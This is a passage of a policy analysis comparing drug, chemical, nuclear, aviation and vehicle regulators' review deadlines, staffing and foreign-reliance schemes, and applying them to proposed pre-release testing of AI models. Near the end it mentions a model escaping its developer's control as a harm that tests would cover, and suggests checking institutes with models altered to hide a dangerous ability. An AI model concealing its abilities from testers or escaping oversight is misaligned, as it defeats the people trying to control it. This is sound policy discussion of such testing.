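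Under the 1938 drug act, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180 days. A drug could therefore reach the market because the FDA lacked the staff to review it in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market partly by finding the application incomplete each time the 60 days were about to run out, which restarted the count. The 1962 amendments required companies to wait for FDA approval, and they still must under the review goals introduced in 1992. If the FDA misses a goal, the company can complain but still may not sell the drug.

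Congress made the same reversal for industrial chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA had not acted within 90 days, or 180 with an extension. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding about the chemical's safety before production can start. The FDA still lets a company begin testing a drug in people if the agency does not object. That is easier to defend, because the first trials involve a few dozen closely watched volunteers and the FDA can halt a trial at any time.

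| Decision | Time limit | If the limit passes without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Selling a new drug, 1938–1962** | 60 days, extendable to 180 | The company may sell it |
| **Selling a new drug today** | Goal of 10 months, or six for priority drugs | The company must wait |
| **Starting a drug trial in people** | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| **Making a new chemical, before 2016** | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company may make it |
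| **Making a new chemical today** | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company must wait |
| **Releasing an AI model under the proposed American AI Security Act** | 30 days, extendable by 30 | The developer may release it |

### The American AI Security Act

The last row of the table comes from a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before releasing a model or a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, but could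 go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

Gottheimer's bill goes well beyond Executive Order 14409, which lets developers decline a review. He argues that private testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not about "stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

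The default is meant to prevent long delays, which is reasonable because developers release new models every few months and a year-long review would in practice be a ban. Companies can also plan around a guaranteed date. The rule gives the administration a reason to staff the reviews properly, since it would be embarrassing to approve a dangerous model because nobody had reviewed it in time.

But under the default, a shortage of testers puts the public at risk, as it did under the 1938 rule. FDA staff who need another month can miss their goal and accept the criticism, while the NSA would lose its power to stop the model if it missed the deadline. Reviewers would get no extra time if developers submitted several models in the same week or answered questions slowly. Kelsey's experience suggests that the rules for starting and stopping the clock would matter more than the number of days. The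 Commerce Department's regulations under the bill could start the clock only when a submission is complete, and pause it while a developer owes the NSA an answer.

It would also make sense for the default when a review deadline passes without a decision to depend on how easily a release can be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if testers find a danger a week late, much as the FDA can halt a trial. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't recall them all. For those releases, the 1962 rule, under which a product isn't approved until the regulator says so, fits better than the one Congress abandoned.

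## Recruiting and keeping engineers against industry pay

A regulator with enough money for reviewers still has to recruit them, and people who understand reactors, flight controls or drug trials can usually work for the companies it regulates instead. Most American agencies pay by the General Schedule, a government-wide scale of 15 grades with a legal cap on pay. The FDA, the NRC and the FAA all have some freedom to hire and pay outside it.

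### Government and industry salaries

In 2024 a federal engineer at grade 13 of the General Schedule in the Washington area, typically someone with several years' experience, earned between about $118,000 and $153,000. The NRC has its own grades, but they closely follow the General Schedule. That May the median nuclear engineer in the United States earned about $127,500 and the median aerospace engineer about $134,800, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The comparison is rough, because the medians cover the whole country and every level of experience, and include some government engineers. Still, the figures suggest that a mid-career engineer doesn't have to give up much salary to work for a regulator.

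The pay gap is harder to close for the most senior people. The General Schedule capped pay at $191,900 in 2024, however scarce a person's skills. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), Mike King, the agency's top staff official, told the commissioners that the NRC was paying more retention bonuses and that some senior staff were reaching the legal limits on total pay. Once they reach those limits, bonuses can do little more to keep them.

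In the NRC's exit surveys from 2025 into 2026, the top reasons for leaving were telework, stress and pay. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (December 2024) had judged the agency effective at keeping its staff, with yearly losses no higher than the federal norm of 7 to 9%, and had praised its flexible work schedules, among other measures. Soon afterwards the new administration ordered federal employees back to the office. A regulator that can't match industry pay relies on offering better working conditions, so it suffers more than a company would when those conditions get worse.

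### Special pay and direct hiring

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 gave the FDA the strongest of these powers. The agency can skip many of the usual hiring steps for scientific, technical and professional staff who work on medical products, and can pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. That was more than twice the ordinary ceiling at the time, and it lets the FDA make a serious offer to an experienced physician or statistician. The results are hard to judge. In January 2022 the GAO found that the FDA still had no agency-wide plan for its medical product staff, so the agency did not know overall which shortages the higher pay had fixed.

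The Atomic Energy Act has let the NRC hire outside many civil service rules for decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But hiring someone still took eight steps and an average of 148 days, according to the account of the inspector general's audit in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Applicants could take another job in that time. A third of the NRC's staff were already eligible to retire, twice the share across the government.

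Direct hiring means appointing a qualified person without the usual competition. NRC managers had wanted more of it since at least 2007. The agency had its own version, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the NRC's main policy directives did not cover the procedure. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress gave the NRC further powers to hire directly, set pay more flexibly, and give bonuses for new recruits and good performance. The direct hiring power covers "exceptionally well-qualified individuals", in the wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Direct hire authority*. Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, was hopeful and told reporters that "smart people are in really, really high demand" (Axios (2024)).

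The NRC told Congress that using the powers would cost between $2.3 million and $5.5 million over two years, Exchange Monitor reported. *Nuclear Power*, a GAO audit published in September 2026, found that by July 2026 the agency had spent $335,000, on performance bonuses for 18 people, and had not used the other two powers. NRC officials gave several reasons, including a reorganization and an unfinished computer tool, postponed several times, for working out which skills the agency lacks. The officials told the commissioners in May that they had posted direct-hire vacancies. They may have meant vacancies under the older authority, which would be consistent with GAO's finding.

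The NRC now reports that hiring someone from outside takes an average of 53 days, down from 148. The two figures may not cover the same steps, since the new one stops when the candidate accepts. The NRC also hired very few people during a government-wide freeze, and filling a few dozen urgent posts quickly is easier than filling several hundred ordinary ones.

Congress exempted the FAA from most civil service personnel rules in 1996. The agency uses this freedom partly to employ chief scientific and technical advisors, who are senior specialists in fields such as flight controls and software. They can advance without becoming managers, which keeps good engineers doing engineering. The 2020 reform act authorized money to hire more specialists, but managers can still overrule these specialists, as they did on the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

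### Bonuses, apprentices and borrowed staff

The NRC has offered recruitment, relocation and retention bonuses for years without finding out whether they work. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the agency had no benchmarks for judging them and recommended that it set some. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to the NRC's chair that June, listed the recommendation as still open. The NRC could measure the bonuses' effect by comparing how long people stay in jobs that qualify for one with how long they stay in similar jobs that don't. Without such a comparison, it may be paying bonuses to people who would have stayed anyway.

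One advantage of apprenticeships for a regulator is that recent graduates give up less salary to join. The NRC's program starts with three months of training in reactors and regulation. Participants then spend five months in each of three offices, at least one of them at a plant or regional office, and take a permanent post after 18 months. The first three groups, which started in 2020, 2022 and 2024, produced 71 graduates. The ADVANCE Act made the program annual, and the NRC planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026. When a commissioner asked in May how many earlier graduates were still at the agency, the staff did not have the figure at hand, but they said practical experience at a plant worked best.

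The NRC also has to train new staff. It runs a technical training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where inspectors and reviewers take courses on how reactors work. Managers need to know who is qualified when they plan a reactor review, but until about two years ago the agency could not tell from its records which employees had completed a given technical qualification. It has since combined the records of more than 80 qualification programs.

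Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities, states and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Borrowed staff keep their old jobs and can serve for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. Borrowing avoids the pay ceiling, but the expertise leaves with the staff, as it did when NASA's engineers finished their work on Toyota for NHTSA. Fellowships and internships can add lasting expertise if they lead to permanent jobs. Over two years, 75 of the NRC's interns moved into its cooperative work program for students, and the agency gave 25 participants in that program permanent posts.

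### Where regulators go next

People who leave a regulator often join the companies it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA. Of the 26 who had left, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. In 2018 the journal *Science* looked at 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on drug approvals and then left for new jobs. Eleven worked or consulted for companies they had recently regulated.

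These numbers are small, and they show only where reviewers went after leaving. The worry is that a reviewer who hopes for a job at a company will go easy on it beforehand, and the numbers don't measure that. Few employers outside the drug industry need someone who can judge a cancer trial, so most reviewers who leave would end up there even if they had been strict.

Research on other agencies has tested this more directly. A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found mostly the opposite. Lawyers who later joined firms defending companies against the commission had, on average, won tougher results while in government, probably because a reputation for skill made them more valuable.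 The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

The difference may be how easily outsiders can see good work. A trial lawyer wins or loses in public, while a patent examiner decides thousands of applications that hardly anyone rereads. If so, the FDA is somewhat protected, because a team reviews each drug, a senior official signs the decision, and the agency publishes its reviews of approved drugs. It would be more exposed where one person's judgment stays confidential, such as in early advice on trial design.

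People who move from industry to a regulator bring knowledge that its staff can't learn on the job. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, worked for the agency, left for a power company and came back as a commissioner. At the May briefing he pressed his staff to plan for successors to senior officials, which he had seen done better elsewhere. A few years at a manufacturer would have helped the FAA engineers who had too little experience with the MAX's technology.

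Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled. Employees must also withdraw from matters involving a company while they discuss a job with it. Longer bans on working in industry would further reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but engineers who could not return to industry would be less willing to join the government. A new testing body could instead compare how its staff treated companies that later hired them with how they treated other companies, as the patent study did.

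### The losses of 2025 and 2026

The NRC's workforce fell 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures reported by Freedom Bunker. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The NRC lost 12.4% of its staff in fiscal 2025, compared with 7.6% the year before and a usual rate of about 7% over the previous 20 years.

The NRC dismissed only four people. It had told senators that it planned no forced layoffs and would rely on "natural attrition" (NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*). But the administration encouraged federal employees to leave by offering deferred resignation, under which they resigned but stayed on the payroll for some months, and it blocked most replacements by freezing hiring. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, 510 permanent employees left the NRC and 59 joined. Two-thirds of those who left had retired, and 112 had taken the deferred resignation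 offer.

At 30 people a year, the apprentice program would take 17 years to train as many people as the agency lost in those 16 months, and the departures included many of the most experienced staff. King said the agency had not done detailed succession planning for about 18 months because of the cuts and the reorganization.

Hiring picked up after the freeze ended for the NRC in January 2026, and by spring new hires outnumbered departures. But the NRC's *Weekly Information Report* (2026) for the week ending August 14 lists two arrivals, two retirements and 15 other departures, six of them student interns who had presumably finished for the summer. Excluding the interns, the NRC lost 11 people, including a nuclear engineer and a reactor examiner, and gained a reactor instructor and a criminal investigator. One week in August is weak evidence of a trend, and a running total would be more useful.

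Whether the NRC now has too few people depends on its future workload. Nieh told senators that more efficient procedures had saved the equivalent of 30 full-time jobs in licensing and 40 in oversight, and NRC officials told the GAO that such measures could eventually save about 300. The agency has also overhired before. It grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 in expectation of a wave of new reactors, most of which were never built, and then shed about 600, according to FEDweek.

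Commissioner Bradley Crowell doubts that the recent pace will last. He told the same hearing that the NRC was meeting its tight deadlines because applications arrived "pretty much" one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. Several at once, for different technologies, would be a harder test. He also worried that the agency lacked people with the right knowledge of advanced reactors. In FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he predicted that "interns and fellows" would replace its most experienced staff. His doubt seems justified for the next few years, because the NRC can simplify a procedure within months but needs much longer to train someone to spot an error in a safety analysis.

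The FDA's losses were more abrupt. In April 2025 the health department laid off about 3,500 FDA employees, close to a fifth of the agency. The department said the cuts would not affect inspectors or the reviewers of drugs, devices and food. But reviewers and inspectors depend on other staff, and the agency soon called some people back. NHTSA, which was already small, dismissed some staff in February 2025, including people who worked on automated driving. That spring Reuters reported that voluntary departures would take it from about 770 employees to about 555.

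### Pay and staffing at the bodies that test AI

CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. The White House removed Collin Burns as its leader in April 2026, his replacement resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. Other staff have also left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

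UK AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 it advertised salaries of up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000) for senior researchers, close to the American civil service ceiling of $195,200 at the time. Britain's advantage is therefore more in the number of people it can hire and the computing it can buy for them than in top pay. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and earlier worked at OpenAI.

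Neither government pays close to what the developers pay. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs with salaries from around $300,000 to more than $500,000, before any shares in the company. Researchers may accept less to do work that matters and to publish it, but CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. If the center could pay up to $400,000, as the FDA can, it could compete for some of these people, but 25 such salaries would use up its present budget.

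## Relying on foreign regulators' tests

A regulator that can't hire enough engineers can use the work of a regulator abroad. Manufacturers sell the same airliners, drugs and reactors in many countries, so regulators would otherwise repeat much of the same work. They save more work when they give up more of their own judgment. Arrangements range from sharing information, with each agency reaching its own conclusions, to mutual recognition, in which regulators accept each other's approvals or inspections as equivalent to their own.

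### Sharing information on a small reactor

In August 2019 the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission agreed to work together on advanced reactors. The NRC's *Memorandum of Cooperation* allows each agency to consider the other's results when it assesses a design, but doesn't require it to. Their best-developed project is on the BWRX-300, a small GE Hitachi reactor that both Ontario Power Generation and the Tennessee Valley Authority want to build. In September 2022 the agencies signed a charter to reduce duplicated work on the reactor and use each other's analysis of it.

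They began with white papers, which a vendor submits for comment before it files any application. One covered the reactor's walls, which GE Hitachi planned to make from steel plates filled with concrete, and another covered the reactor's overall safety strategy. Both agencies received the same documents at about the same time and issued joint reports. The Canadian commission found the proposals generally consistent with its rules but listed areas that needed more work, Nuclear Engineering International reported. GE Hitachi then sent both agencies a formal report on the walls, which they also reviewed together.

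Canada licensed construction of the first BWRX-300 in April 2025, and the NRC approved the American one in September 2026. The NRC's 14-month review followed several years of preparation with the Canadians, so it is a poor measure of how fast the agency could review an unfamiliar design. It is hard to say how much time the cooperation saved. According to the work plan for the first joint review of the walls, sharing insights would not affect either agency's schedule.

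The approach suits questions that are new to both countries. According to the American Nuclear Society's *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*, Westinghouse sent both agencies its plan to ship a very small reactor from the factory with its fuel already loaded, something neither has ever licensed.

### Reviewing cancer drugs in parallel

The FDA's cancer specialists also started by sharing information. Under confidentiality agreements, they held regular calls about pending applications with the EMA, and later with Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Japan. The FDA describes the aim as understanding why the agencies differed, not reaching consensus. On these calls, FDA staff noticed that other countries often had no application for a drug the FDA was reviewing or had already approved. Richard Pazdur, then the head of the FDA's cancer center, told The Cancer Letter that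 some companies waited several years before applying there (*In a globe-spanning action, FDA and regulators in Australia, Canada jointly approve*).

In May 2019 the FDA started Project Orbis, in which a company applies to several regulators at about the same time. The FDA coordinates the reviews, the reviewers discuss the evidence as they assess it, and each country makes its own decision. A 2020 paper, *Project Orbis*, reports 16 projects in the first year. Each project can involve applications in several countries, so there were 60 applications in total, which led to 38 approvals.

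The project mainly helps patients outside the United States, who can get a drug sooner. But the FDA chooses the drugs, partly for "impressive results", so a high approval rate is a poor guide to how strict the reviews are. A smaller agency still makes its own decision, but it works to the FDA's timetable, and its reviewers may hesitate to refuse a drug that their American colleagues are about to approve.

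The EMA has not joined the project. Citeline's *New Oncologics Overwhelmingly Approved In US Before EU* looked at 14 cancer therapies approved in both the US and the EU and found a median gap of 6.8 months between the two approvals. The FDA says it can't add more countries to the project, which suggests that coordinating parallel reviews takes a lot of staff time.

### Britain's recognition route

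Reliance goes further, because the second regulator uses the first one's finished assessment but still makes its own decision. After Britain left the European Union, its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) could no longer take part in the EMA's shared work. Since January 2024, the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* has let companies apply in Britain using an approval from a "reference regulator". The reference regulators are those of the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland, Singapore and Europe. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days on recent, simple approvals, and within 110 days on older or more complicated ones.

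The company must supply the foreign regulator's complete assessment, with nothing blacked out except personal information. This is the most useful condition in the scheme because the full assessment shows where the reviewers had doubts and how they settled them, while a certificate shows only that the drug passed.

The reference regulators are not equal in practice. In 2025 the official who runs the scheme said that companies using an EMA approval could expect an answer within 60 days, because British requirements resemble the EMA's, but that others might wait longer, according to Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*. The MHRA approved 16 drugs with new active ingredients in the first half of 2024, and 15 of those approvals relied on a European decision. Thirteen of the 15 came through an older procedure that accepted only European decisions, so the figure can't show which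 regulators companies prefer now that they have a choice.

Letting companies choose which foreign approval to cite is also a weakness. The FDA and the EMA reached different decisions about rosiglitazone on similar evidence, and under a scheme like Britain's, a company with two approvals can cite the more generous one. The MHRA can still refuse, but in 60 days its staff are unlikely to find a mistake that the first regulator missed.

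### Accepting each other's factory inspections

The European Union and the United States recognize each other's inspections of drug factories, but not each other's drug approvals. Inspectors check whether a factory keeps its equipment clean, follows its procedures and investigates bad batches. Regulators agree more about those matters than about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

The US and the EU took two attempts to start relying on each other's drug inspections. They signed an agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented it. From 2014 the FDA sent experts to watch European officials audit each of the EU's 28 national inspectorates, and it checked that each country protected confidential reports and had rules against conflicts of interest. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes this work. A new agreement took effect in November 2017, and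 the FDA added countries as they passed, finishing in July 2019.

The FDA accepts some countries' inspections only in part. For example, it does not accept Malta's inspections of factories making sterile drugs, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines, and both sides may still inspect in each other's territory at any time. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of medicine made in the United States if it was tested there, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case.

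By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. That year it cut its routine inspections there by 25%, according to RAPS. Later figures count the partners' inspections that the FDA used, not the inspections it avoided. *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) gives 44 in fiscal 2022, 190 in 2023 and 198 in 2024, including British and, later, Swiss inspections. For 2025, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists 61 partner inspections alongside 1,248 of the agency's own, and separately says that the agency used 69 to judge new applications. The drop from 198 may partly reflect a change in what the FDA counts.

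On these numbers, the savings are real but modest. Nobody has shown whether the FDA put the freed inspectors to better use, or whether drug quality changed. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found a surprising lack of data on the successes and problems of such agreements around the world. Abdoo, an FDA official, agreed that the agency needed more data.

### How one country validates another's aircraft

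Aviation regulators combine reliance and recognition. Under international rules, the country where a company designs an aircraft issues the main type certificate. Other countries then validate it, meaning they check part of the work and issue their own certificate. Bilateral agreements, such as the one between the United States and the EU that took effect in 2011, set out how much they check.

The foreign authority first compares its own rules with the home authority's. It then picks the features it wants to study itself, usually new technology or points where the rules differ, and accepts the home authority's findings on the rest. For minor changes to an approved design, it may do no technical review. It can always ask for more data or refuse approval.

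Relying on a foreign regulator's tests works well as long as that regulator has done the checking. On the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated most of its findings to Boeing, so foreign authorities that accepted them were relying on Boeing. According to The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026), John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the airplane.

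### Foreign responses to the MAX

The second MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on March 12. That evening, the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the airplane. Canada grounded it on March 13, hours before the United States did. Regulators normally wait for the country that certified a design to act first, because it has the most information. China and Europe acted before investigators had read the flight recorders, largely because two nearly new airplanes had crashed in similar ways within five months. They were right to do so, but they acted out of caution, not because they had analyzed the flight controls better than the FAA.

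EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and examine more of the flight controls than just the software that had caused the crashes. Its pilots flew the MAX in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding that November, and EASA lifted its own ten weeks later with some extra conditions. EASA let pilots disable a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of data on the angle of attack.

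A second review was therefore feasible, and it produced a few improvements that the first had not. China waited until December 2021 to clear the design, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Relations between China and the United States were poor by then, and outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

Validation has been slower since the crashes. Gradek said Canadian officials now want to go through American designs "like a fine-tooth comb", and that staff retirements and transfers have added to the delays.

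### The threat over Canadian aircraft

On January 29, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified four business jets built by Gulfstream, an American company. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. Gulfstream's main rival is Canada's Bombardier, whose newest jet the FAA had approved the month before. More than 5,400 Canadian-made airplanes and helicopters were on the American register, many of them flown by airlines. White House officials later said the threat applied only to new aircraft. The FAA appeared to have no legal power to revoke a certificate for economic reasons, according to The Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft*.

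The FAA had certified Gulfstream's G500, G600, G700 and G800 between 2018 and 2025. Gradek said Canada withheld approval because it feared ice could form in their fuel systems, and because the FAA had granted an exemption that let Gulfstream certify the jets first and deal with icing later. For the G700 and G800, that exemption runs until the end of 2026. European regulators had nonetheless approved both, according to Journal de l'Aviation's *Transport Canada validates Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 certifications* (2026).

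Canada approved all four in February, within a month of the threat. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied any political pressure and said that Gulfstream's applications had been "at various stages". But Associated Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026) reported that the deadline for solving the icing problem on the two newer models was still months away. Richard Leblanc, a governance professor at York University, said in Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* that Transport Canada should explain what had changed, but he did not claim that it had cut corners.

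Given the timing, the threat probably at least hurried the approvals, but this does not show that the jets are unsafe or that Canada had delayed them to protect Bombardier. Trump claimed in August that Canada had refused to approve the jets for ten years, although the oldest of the four received FAA approval less than eight years before Canada accepted it. In September, after trade talks collapsed, he declared that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States.

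The approvals may have ended one dispute while weakening the system by which regulators accept each other's certificates, because other regulators can rely on a Canadian or American certificate only if they believe that engineers made the decision. Airline officials similarly warned in January that decertifying aircraft for economic reasons would give other countries a powerful weapon.

### Why American and European cars need separate approval

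Under a 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicles, a country that applies one of the common regulations, such as those on brakes or headlamps, must accept approvals that other members have granted under the same regulation. A manufacturer whose brakes are approved in one of these countries can therefore sell them in the others without another test. More than 50 parties have joined, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

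The United States has not joined the UN agreement on recognizing vehicle approvals because manufacturers certify their own cars there, so the government has no approvals to exchange. Some of the UN regulations also leave more to an approval authority's judgment than NHTSA's standards do. The United States instead joined a 1998 agreement under which countries develop common technical rules and each decides whether to adopt them. That agreement does not require any country to accept a foreign approval.

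In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. The statement set no date or method and did not itself change either side's law. The factory agreement was based on years of audits meant to show that the inspectorates were equally capable, but the car statement cited no comparable work.

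The two sets of rules appear to protect people in different ways. In a 2015 study for a carmakers' association, during earlier trade talks, American and European researchers compared crash records. Occupants of cars built to European standards had a lower risk of serious injury in front and side collisions, and occupants of cars built to American standards did better in rollovers. The rollover result fits the rules, since Europe has no equivalent of NHTSA's roof-strength test for cars. The people most at risk from a large American pickup would be those outside it. Europe requires crash protection for pedestrians, but American standards did not when the two sides made the statement, and European safety groups objected for that reason.

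If Europe recognized American standards, it would also admit cars that no authority had examined before sale, and would depend on later checks by NHTSA and its own authorities.

### Joint testing by AI institutes

National AI institutes have so far shared information and run some joint tests. In November 2024 ten of them, including the American, British, Japanese, Singaporean and EU bodies, formed an international network. Its members have since tested several models together, in different languages and as agents that carry out tasks. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

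The network's exercises were mostly about method. Scores could change with the number of attempts a model got, the wording of the instructions, and whether people or another AI model did the grading. An institute would therefore need the exact version of the model, the settings and the full logs to interpret a foreign score.

An institute relying on another's tests would also need to read the other institute's doubts, as the MHRA does. Developers share secrets with each institute under separate agreements, which may not let the institute pass them on. Drug companies solve this by sending the first regulator's assessment to the second themselves, and AI developers could do the same. Government secrecy is harder to get around. As long as the American center publishes no assessments, most foreign institutes would have to take its conclusions on trust.

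The institutes could check each other's competence faster than the FDA checked Europe's inspectors by giving every member the same set of models, some deliberately altered to hide a dangerous ability, and seeing which members found it. The others could accept a passing institute's results for that kind of test only, as the FDA accepts Malta's inspections of some factories but not those making sterile drugs. Each institute would also have to keep the right to run its own test, and a government that relied on the others would still need enough staff to know when to use that right.

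## What carries over to AI model testing

In 2026 a White House adviser and people at three leading AI developers proposed how the government should check new models. Most named an existing regulator to copy, but they chose different ones, with different powers to stop a product. Congress has enacted none of the proposals.

### Four proposals and the regulators behind them

On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Congress adopted that rule for drugs in 1962. The executive order President Trump signed within four weeks asked only for voluntary access. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House AI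 adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", as TechCentral reported.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, chose the FAA as a precedent for AI regulation. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models resemble cars, airplanes and drugs because the economy needs them but a bad design can kill many people. He proposed mandatory testing for the largest models and a government power to block or reverse the release of any that fail. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. A government agency could do the testing, or it could license and inspect private testers.

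Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it publicly.

Anthropic's suggested limits would make the agency less like the FAA. Under one option, the agency could act only in listed cases, such as when a report is missing, when an evaluator lacks enough independence, time or access, or when the company or its evaluator finds a significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

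Anthropic later gave members of Congress an even narrower draft bill, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

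An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA finds that its design complies, so the manufacturer loses time when the evidence is unclear. Under the draft bill, a company could release a model unless officials persuaded a judge that a disaster was near. This would put officials in a position closer to NHTSA's when it thinks a car is unsafe. The government had shut down Anthropic's models in June without any settled procedure, which probably explains some of the caution.

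By November 30 Amodei was asking for more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. Under these principles, officials could halt training and internal use as well as release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A developer would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

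In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would provide most of the money so that the AI body could afford top researchers and large amounts of computing. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

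Within days the administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and gives it the authority to fine or expel them. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan copies FINRA's funding without these compulsory powers. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, said that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard", TechCentral reported.

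OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory testing by a body that cannot block releases. Once CAISSI (called CAISI in June) had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it. The center would recommend fixes, and the company would decide whether to release the model and publish the findings with its response. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, as under the American AI Security Act.

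In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's blueprint and points out that such a rule binds companies least when the testers are busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She accepts the value of keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers, but objects that publishing a warning does not prevent the release, and that suing a company after a catastrophe does not undo it.

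### The case against copying drug approval

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also examined the idea of an FDA for AI. In Carpenter (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes a government license depend on it. They argue that this system would be a poor fit for the most advanced AI models if "simplistically applied".

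They give four reasons. The product that needs a license is hard to define. Nobody can put meaningful probabilities on many of the harms, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. The risks may spread from one person or system to others. And many organizations build, adapt and use a model, whereas a drug application has one sponsor. They expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of these obstacles, and they don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

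How serious the obstacles are depends on which part of a regulator's work someone wants to copy.

### A product that keeps changing

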